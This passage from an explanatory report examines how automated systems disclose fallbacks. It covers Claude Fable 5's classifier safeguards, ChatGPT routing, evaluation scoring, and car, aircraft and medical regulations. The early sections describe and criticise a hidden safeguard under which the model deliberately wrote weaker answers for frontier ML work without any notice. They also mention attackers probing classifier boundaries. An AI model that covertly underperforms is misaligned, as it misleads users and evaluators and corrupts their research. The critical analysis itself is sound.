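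In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post reviewing the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but concludes that Anthropic chose wrongly. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz replies that if 3% of requests come from people who now worry about sabotage, that does far more harm than visibly downgrading 0.3% of requests. Users then suspect every odd answer about machine learning. Many people on social media already insisted that the real rate must be higher, and they had no way to check.

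The rate would also have varied widely around that average, because Anthropic expected the limits to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests or more. Large AI companies probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but a team working on training infrastructure could still have encountered the safeguard many times a day.

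A hidden limit can mislead such a team as well as slow it down. If a researcher asks Fable to implement a new training method, runs the code and gets a poor result, the method may be bad, or Fable may have deliberately written a weak version of it. The researcher can't tell which and may abandon a good idea or publish a false negative. An open refusal would delay the researcher by an afternoon but leave the experiment sound. Willison raised a similar objection to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

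Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. A notice does not address Howard's objection, because he objects to the restriction itself. Willison likewise welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

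Anthropic gave way almost at once, telling Fortune by the afternoon of 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

That warning fits Anthropic's original argument that a visible safeguard is less precise. But Anthropic's announcement gave no false-positive rates for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much precision was lost. Mowshowitz estimated that Fable's visible safeguards together fired on roughly 5% of ordinary requests, more than 150 times the rate Anthropic had given for the hidden safeguard. His estimate is one blogger's impression, and it also covers biology and cybersecurity.

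### What users and programmers see now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what currently happens when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1. The service reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation, notifies the user of the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Blocked requests about biology and chemistry now go to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8.

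Unlike a sound or flashing light, the label stays attached to the answer, so someone who missed the notice or returns to the conversation a month later can still see which model wrote each reply. Because the label reports only the switch, it is true even when the classifier has made a mistake.

After the switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. This avoids the rapid switching back and forth that control engineers prevent with two thresholds, though here a person decides when to return. Switching back may not work, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message.

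Users can also turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request for Fable or send it to a less capable model. This lets the user choose what happens instead of only being told about a switch, which suits someone who would rather have no answer than one from the wrong model. The pause would be less welcome to someone who has left the software working on a long task.

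The checks also cover everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user may therefore trigger a fallback with text they didn't write and haven't seen. Without a notice, they would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes much the same design for Opus 5 and 5.5, except that those models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning instead of passing them to a second model.

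When programmers connect their own software to Claude, there is no automatic fallback by default, and a blocked request returns a refusal with a reason code. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) listed three codes on launch day: cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. There was no code for frontier model development, presumably because the hidden safeguard would have returned what looked like a normal answer. Anthropic has since added that code.

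A program that uses automatic fallback can miss that Opus is answering. Once a conversation has moved to Opus, later requests may go straight there, and Bricken and colleagues warn that those replies don't include a marker for the switch. The program has to check the usage record, which lists the model used for each attempt. A company that counts its answers by the model it requested will get the wrong totals. If several AI agents share a session, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus, so a user can be working with two models at once.

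Anthropic has also made probing more expensive without hiding the result. At launch, it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for these blocks in biology, reasoning extraction and frontier model development, to "disrupt coordinated attacks". Someone who tests a thousand wordings to find the classifier's boundary pays for each one. Honest users also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake, although Anthropic says these categories have the lowest false-positive rates.

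### Why evaluators need the label

People who test language models give them a set of tasks and report the share the models complete. A fallback interferes with this measurement in a way that readers can't see from the score alone. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that a refused task usually scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed.

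Suppose a test has 100 tasks, Fable could solve 80% of them and Opus 60%, and the classifiers flag 20 tasks that are no harder than the rest.

| What happens to the 20 flagged tasks | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fable answers them normally | 80 |
| The service refuses them and they score zero | 64 |
| Opus answers them | 76 |
| Fable answers them at a hidden handicap and solves 30% | 70 |

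An evaluator who sees only the total might report any of these as Fable's ability. If each answer is labeled, the evaluator can separate the 80 tasks that Fable handled from the 20 that it did not. Fable solved 64 of those 80, which is its correct score, at least for the kind of task that the classifiers let through. In the last row, labels don't help because all 100 answers carry Fable's name.

The right figure also depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to buy the service needs the score with the safeguards on, which is 76 in the example with automatic fallback, while someone studying how dangerous the underlying model could be needs the 80. Anthropic reports that Fable performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers keep passing the tasks to Opus. That result badly understates Fable's own skill, since Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored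 far ahead of Opus on tests such as finding ways to exploit software flaws.

The institute's software records which model produced each answer, counts the fallbacks in every task and can treat a refusal as an error instead of a failed attempt. However, when a second model answers successfully, the service does not report which classifier blocked the first. Evaluators can correct a score because they know a switch took place, but they cannot find out whether the biology classifier is flagging harmless chemistry questions.

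### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2025. In early September, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many liked for its warmth, complained that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

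In October, OpenAI began sending such messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant instead. Users still had to ask which model was active. Telling users only when they ask is a weaker form of announcement than a dashboard icon, because a person who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask, but would still see a label like Anthropic's.

OpenAI also had a different purpose, which was to move people to a model it thought would handle distress better. It saw the switch as an upgrade, but many of the users experienced it as a loss. There is a reasonable case for a discreet switch here, since a notice saying the system has detected signs of distress could embarrass or alarm someone during a difficult conversation. A neutral label with the model's name would avoid that, though a regular user might soon work out what it meant.

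### Complaints as evidence, and the time to act on a notice

These disputes are good evidence that some users care about undisclosed changes and that a company will alter its policy when enough of them object, but they provide very little evidence about safety. Neither company has published a comparison between users who received a notice and users who did not, and the complaints do not show whether anyone was harmed by relying on the wrong model. They also do not show whether visible safeguards have helped attackers, who have no reason to report their success.

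Complaints also depend on somebody finding out. Researchers objected to Fable's hidden limits within hours because Anthropic had described them in the system card. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, there might have been no complaints, and a count of complaints would have made the service look better because it was less open.

Announcing a fallback is also easier in a chat service than in a car. The user can take a minute to read the notice, compare the answer with another source or ask again, and the service can stop and wait for the user's decision. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in the five seconds a driver might take to read and understand a message of the same length. A chat user also doesn't have to take over the steering, so a needless reaction does little harm, and r and c in the decision rule are both close to zero for a small label beside a paragraph of text.

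An insulin pump lies between the two. Its user often has an hour or more before a poor dose becomes dangerous, enough time to wake up, check the reading and change a sensor. But the alarm interrupts sleep and is one of many the user must attend to, so it is much more disruptive than a label on a screen.

In a chat service, the usefulness of a notice also depends on somebody reading the answers as they arrive. If a programmer leaves Fable working on a long task overnight with automatic switching on, Opus may take over at two in the morning and write the remaining code. The programmer would see the notice in the morning, when the weaker model's work may already be spread over dozens of files. With automatic switching off, the task would pause at two and the remaining code would not be written, but the programmer would know which model had written everything up to that point.

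## Proposed disclosure designs and what the rules require

A fallback notice is useful only if it reaches a person or another program in time to act on it. Designers have proposed several ways to do this, from a dashboard label to a message that other software must obey. Regulators already require some of them in cars and aircraft, while others exist only in papers and small demonstrations.

### Mode indicators and graded alerts

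The simplest design is a light or label that always shows the current mode. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires one for Level 2 driver assistance in the countries that apply it. The car must show the driver whether a feature that is switched on is "active", meaning that it is helping to drive, or in "stand-by", meaning that it is not.

An indicator with these two states cannot reveal a fallback in which the car keeps steering. In the opening example, the steering is active before, during and after the glare, so the label never changes. The designer would have to add another label, such as "basic steering", and the driver would still have to look at it. In Louw and colleagues' simulator experiment, a dashboard icon changed at every failure, yet drivers left the lane in about one failure in seven.

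Alerts graded by urgency depend less on the driver looking. The certification rules for airliners use three grades. A warning means the crew must know and act at once, a caution means they must know at once and act soon, and an advisory means they should know and may have to act later. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow. A car could grade its fallbacks the same way, with an advisory when the baseline controller is steering on an empty motorway, a caution when debris is likely and a warning when the driver has to take over.

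Pilots have used graded alerts for decades. Grading the same fallback differently depending on the road ahead is only a proposal, and it relies on the car correctly judging how likely the driver is to be needed. Tesla turned its "FSD Degraded" alert yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message would not qualify as a caution in an airliner, because aviation rules require both warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses.

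### Dials and vibration

A margin display shows how close the vehicle is to the point where it can no longer avoid a hazard. In the earlier example of a filter that corrects braking, the margin h is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. Dividing h by the speed gives how many seconds the car can hold that speed before it must brake as hard as it can. At 20 m/s, this is 3 seconds at 100 m from the obstacle, 1.5 seconds at 70 m, and zero at 40 m.

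A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must therefore start reacting by the 70 m mark. The filter in that example begins to correct a steady speed at 60 m, when the margin is 1 second. If the dial lit up only then, this driver could not stop the car in time, so the reading has to be visible well before that point.

Vibration can convey the margin to someone who is not looking. Many airliners have a stick shaker, a motor that shakes the control column when the wing is close to a stall. A car's seat or steering wheel could vibrate more strongly as the margin shrinks. Experiments with reliability displays give some reason to expect a benefit, but those displays showed how well the automation was working, not the distance to a hazard. A margin display doesn't show which controller is driving. Three seconds of margin is less reassuring if the car can brake for an obstacle but cannot steer around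 it, so the driver needs the mode label too.

The display label is harder to write when there are several backups. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) built a safety filter for a human-driven tracked robot. A neural network estimates where the driver wants to go and chooses a backup controller to suit. During training, its choices came to match the driver's own labels 97% of the time, and they also ran the system on a real robot. "Backup active" would mean little to this driver, because one backup might stop the robot and another might turn it, so the display would have to name the manoeuvre.

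### The dependability cage and its remote supervisor

A driverless vehicle has to send its fallback notice to someone elsewhere. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery van with an onboard monitor, called a dependability cage, that reports to a person in a remote control centre.

The cage runs two checks. It uses the van's speed and steering to calculate a safe zone in front of the van, then counts the lidar points inside it. Too many points mean there is an obstacle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops in the dark or when a leaf covers the lens. If either check fails, the cage triggers an emergency stop and alerts the control centre, where the operator can see the van's driving mode, the state of its sensors, and live camera and lidar data.

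The operator's response depends on the cause. If a garbage can partly blocks the lane, the operator can switch the van to "limited autonomous driving", which lets it pass closer to obstacles while the operator watches. If someone is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until they have gone. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the postman to remove them.

The cage and the operator can both reduce the van's autonomy, but only the operator can restore it. Once the van has passed the garbage can, it requests its normal mode, and the operator checks that the problem is over before agreeing. This prevents the van from switching back and forth by itself, but it means the van has to wait for a free operator. If 20 vans each stopped three times an hour and each stop took an operator two minutes to resolve, the 120 minutes of work every hour would keep two operators constantly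 busy.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the system on a one-eighth-scale model car and then on a full-size electric vehicle on a test track. When they put a translucent bag over the camera, the cage requested an emergency stop. They also drove the vehicle towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s and report that, after some adjustment, the cage requested the stop "1 m before impact". If the request came that late, the vehicle could not have avoided the object, because even at 5 m/s a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop. The figure may instead describe where the vehicle came to rest, but the paper gives no stopping distances.

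The researchers call their evaluation qualitative, and it includes no measurements of operator response times. Their design allows a program to check the mode-switching logic exhaustively and confirm that the van is always in one of four modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote manual driving or emergency stop. That check assumes negligible delay on the radio link, and it cannot show whether the operator notices the message.

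The van has to report its fallback because it has stopped and can't restart alone, so the demonstration doesn't test whether an announcement helps when the backup could have carried on. In a planned version that comes closer to that case, the van would ask for limited autonomy without stopping first, then steer around the obstacle while the operator supervised. The operator would already have to be paying attention, much like a driver.

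### Flags that other software has to obey

A notice can also go to another program, but that program may ignore it, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot ignored the GPS receiver's validity marker. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a design for AI agents that runs a check just before an action takes effect, so the program requesting the action cannot skip it.

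In this design, an agent's permissions depend on current evidence that it can use them safely. Each time the permissions change, a version number rises by one. Every action carries the version number from when it was approved, and a gateway rejects the action if that number is out of date. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 and then waits in a queue. Meanwhile, the system reduces the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, and the version becomes 42. The gateway rejects the old order, which then needs a new approval.

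The same method could work in a car. Suppose the route-planning software requests a lane change while the neural network is steering, and the baseline controller takes over before the manoeuvre starts. If the baseline controller cannot change lanes, the car's version number rises and the steering software rejects the old request. The route planner does not need any information about glare or neural networks.

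However, the number changes only when the permissions do. If a weaker model took over with the same permissions, the number would not change, and other software would treat the output as normal. Shajari includes a separate, optional version number for other conditions, which a designer could tie to the identity of the model or controller. The gateway also has to cover every route by which an action can take effect. Shajari has tested the design only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker and does not claim that the results extend to other fields.

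Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a broader architecture in which software combines several kinds of evidence into a confidence decision. The possible outcomes are to proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, fall back, escalate to a person or terminate. Falling back and proceeding with a warning are separate outcomes, so a designer who wants every fallback to carry a warning would have to specify that. The architecture is a draft. Sharma and Shah claim no performance results and leave the detailed rules for combining confidence to a later document.

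### One fallback from start to finish

The designs work best together, because each informs a different recipient. Suppose the car in the opening example is a Level 3 car travelling at 20 m/s, its driver is reading, and a remote supervisor can be called for help. The table shows what happens when a fallback lasts too long. The escalation after 4 seconds and the stop after 10 seconds follow UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping. The other timings are invented.

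| Time | Event | Log and other software | Driver | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Glare triggers the monitor and the baseline controller takes over | Log records the cause and the controller; version changes from 7 to 8, which cancels a waiting lane change | Icon: "Basic steering, cannot avoid obstacles" | No message |
| 10 s | The map shows roadworks 800 m ahead | Log records the alert | Chime and a larger message | No message |
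| 30 s | The glare continues, with 400 m left | Log records the takeover request | "Take over now", with a sound and vibration | Notice that help may be needed |
| 34 s | The driver has not responded | Log records the escalation | Louder sound and stronger vibration | No new message |
| 40 s | The driver has still not responded, with 200 m left | Version 9 permits only a controlled stop | "Stopping", and the hazard flashers come on | Alarm with live camera images |
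| 45 s | The car has stopped 150 m before the roadworks | Log records the stop | "Stopped. Help is on the line" | Voice link to the driver |
| Later | The supervisor confirms that the cameras have recovered and the driver restarts the system | Version 10 restores normal permissions; log records who confirmed | "Full steering restored", with a short tone | Case closed |

If the glare had passed after 20 seconds, the monitor would have waited until the camera images had been good for several seconds, and the neural network would then have resumed steering without anyone's approval. A driver should learn of a fallback's end in the same way as its start, so a driver who had heard the chime would hear a short tone and see that full steering was back. If the fallback had ended before the chime, only the icon would change back.

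A manufacturer could also use the log to count the fallbacks that ended safely.

This design might not be legal under UN Regulation 157. The car could delay the takeover request for 30 seconds only if the baseline controller still met the regulation's requirements by itself. If the glare counted as a failure affecting the system's operation, the car would have to issue the request immediately.

### Rules for cars

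UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

According to the text on MarkLines, the system must manage all situations while it is active, including failures. When it asks the driver to take over, it must suspend whatever the driver was doing on the car's screens. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to stop. The regulation requires an immediate takeover request after a failure that affects the system's operation. For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event. The car must keep a record of takeover requests, serious failures and controlled stops.

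These duties all concern a driver who may have to act. If the baseline controller can manage the situation, they do not clearly require the car to report that the controller has taken over.

UNECE Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems and has been in force since 22 September 2024, goes further. The car must notify the driver immediately when it detects that a feature has exceeded its "system boundaries", the regulation's term for operating limits. The feature must then go into stand-by, and the manufacturer must prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active. If the car detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must tell the driver with "appropriate lead time". It must also report detected failures, including blocked sensors, and show which features remain available.

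The manufacturer sets the boundaries, however, subject to review by the approval authority. The glare example could therefore fall under the regulation in three ways:

- If the manufacturer lists strong glare as a boundary, the car has to notify the driver at once.
- If the glare counts as a failure because it blinds the camera, the car has to report the failure and withdraw the affected assistance safely.
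- If the manufacturer describes the baseline controller as part of normal operation in glare, the feature is still active and within its boundaries, so the specific duties to notify the driver may not apply.

The car's messages would still have to encourage the driver to understand the system's state and capabilities. An approval authority could use this general duty to demand a notice in the last case, but the wording is open to dispute.

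The regulation also requires a manufacturer to document any boundary that the car cannot detect and to explain why this does not make the system unsafe.

The UNECE regulation sets deadlines in seconds for responding to an inattentive driver, but gives no such figures for when the system degrades or reaches its limits. Above 10 km/h, the car must ask a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds to look back. Within another 3 seconds, it must make the request more intense and include a sound or vibration, and within 5 seconds after that, it must tell the driver to take control. If the driver remains disengaged, the car must begin its response to an unavailable driver no later than 18 seconds after they looked away.

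Governments are already revising these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to amend the clause on detecting boundaries and switching features. A larger set of amendments went forward for a vote in June 2026 and would extend hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts by itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative objected that this could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If drivers do less, they will find it harder to notice a fallback without an announcement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another amendment would add the driver-assistance system's status to the data a car records around a crash. This would help crash investigators but would not capture fallbacks that ended safely.

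Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The final changes numbered the regulation 185 and amended its requirements for fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* also mentions provisions for storing driving data and monitoring vehicles in service. Governments have six months to object after the UN formally notifies them of a regulation, so this one cannot be in force yet.

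A safety case could suit fallback announcements well, because the right choice depends on whether the vehicle carries a driver, a passenger or only parcels. But a manufacturer could use weak evidence to argue against announcing fallbacks, and the approval authority would need to know enough to object.

The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries outside the UN approval system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes similar requirements for a safety case and for monitoring after deployment. The United States does not apply UN Regulations 157 and 171, so NHTSA is investigating Tesla over whether late or missing alerts amount to a safety defect, not over whether it broke UNECE's notification rules.

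### Rules for aircraft

The certification rules for airliners come closest to requiring a system to announce a fallback. Under section 25.1329 of the US rules, which has a European equivalent, the autopilot system must show the current mode, including "transitions, and reversions". A reversion is an automatic change to another mode, often a simpler one, so the system must show it even if the autopilot continues to fly. The position of a switch is not enough, because it shows only what the pilot selected, which may differ from what the system is doing.

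Section 25.672 covers failures in automatic systems that the aircraft needs to handle properly. The pilot must receive a clear warning of any failure that could become unsafe "if the pilot were not aware of" it. The manufacturer therefore has to ask whether it would be dangerous for the pilot not to know, even if the pilot does not have to take over. Flight recorders on airliners also store autopilot modes, so investigators can check afterwards what the system did.

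These rules predate neural networks. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning that assists or works with people. It recommends monitoring whether the system's inputs and outputs stay within their intended limits, and informing the relevant users when they don't. It also recommends telling users about unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and recording enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications. The guidance and the proposed specifications are not binding.

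ASTM International's F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, is the closest thing aviation has to a standard for the Simplex architecture. It is voluntary, and a manufacturer that follows it still has to meet the certification rules on what the crew must know.

### Rules for medical devices

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for medical devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2007 and amended it in 2013 and 2020. It treats "fallback mode" as a distinct state that the manufacturer has to plan for, and it covers alarms and logging of the controller's variables. The standard is voluntary, but regulators can accept compliance with it as evidence that a device is safe.

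In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance, also non-binding, on the same kind of device. It recommends that manufacturers plan for the loss of automatic control, including how the user will learn of the change and continue treatment. The FDA does have a binding regulation for insulin pumps that accept commands from a separate controller. Such a pump must keep treatment safe if its connection to the controller fails, and it must log malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. An engineer could use the log to see when the pump lost its controller, but a sleeping patient would still need an alarm to wake them.

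### The EU AI Act

Articles 12 to 15 of the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions that explain a system's abilities, its limits and the circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can detect anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires robustness and gives backup plans as one way to achieve it.

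None of these articles specifically requires a notice when a backup takes over. But Article 14 seems better read as requiring one when the backup is noticeably weaker, because overseers cannot detect an anomaly if the screen looks normal. A provider could argue that its instructions already explain that the backup exists. The Act sets no deadline for such a notice.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars and civil aircraft are largely outside Articles 13 to 15 because EU legislators left them to the rules for each industry. A general chat service is not high-risk by itself, so these articles would not normally have prevented Anthropic from hiding its limits on Claude Fable 5.

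### The rules compared

| Rule | Status | Must the fallback be announced? | To whom? | How soon? | Must it be recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where applied; in force since January 2021 | Yes, if the driver has to take over | Driver | Immediately after a failure; earlier for a foreseeable event | Yes, for takeover requests, serious failures and controlled stops |
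| UN Regulation 171 | Binding where applied; in force since September 2024 | Yes, for detected failures and boundaries | Driver | Immediately at a boundary, or with "appropriate lead time" before it | Manufacturers monitor systems in service |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted June 2026; not yet in force | The safety case has to justify the fallback design | Depends on who is in the vehicle | Depends on the safety case | Yes, it includes data-storage requirements |
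| US airliner rules and European equivalents | Binding for certification | Yes, for autopilot reversions and failures that are unsafe if unknown | Pilots | In time to act | Yes, for autopilot modes |
| EASA concept paper on AI | Guidance, 2024 | Recommended when the system leaves its limits | Relevant users | In time to act | Recommended |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary; revised 2021 | No legal duty of its own | Set by certification rules | Set by certification rules | Set by certification rules |
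| IEC 60601-1-10 | Voluntary; last amended 2020 | Covered by its provisions on alarms | Clinician or patient | Depends on the risk | Covers logging of the controller's variables |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Guidance, 2023 | Recommended | User of the device | In time to continue treatment | No binding duty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding law; duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific duty | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies | No deadline | Yes, under Article 12 |

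### Where the duties stop

The car rules focus on whether the driver has to take over or the system has left its stated limits. A fallback that leaves the car in control may meet neither condition, even if the driver still expects the car to steer around debris. A manufacturer can also widen this gap without changing the car by describing the baseline controller's driving as normal operation.

A second gap concerns the return to normal. The airliner rules require the autopilot to show every change of mode, including a return to the original one. Under Regulation 171, the driver would see a feature go from stand-by to active. But if both controllers count as active, the regulation may not specifically require the car to announce the switch to the simpler controller or the switch back.

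The rules for cars also focus on the driver and on records for later use. They do not clearly require a car to send its route-planning software a signal when the steering becomes less capable. An approval authority might examine this as part of the overall safety design, but manufacturers have no common format to follow. Two suppliers could each build a sound component and still repeat the mistake on the Royal Majesty.

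Regulators could close the main gap by adapting the test in section 25.672 for cars. A car would have to announce an internal switch if a driver who did not know about it could be in danger. Slower driving under the baseline controller would probably not require an announcement, but losing the ability to avoid obstacles often would. The manufacturer would need evidence of what drivers expect the car to do and how they react when they learn that it can't.
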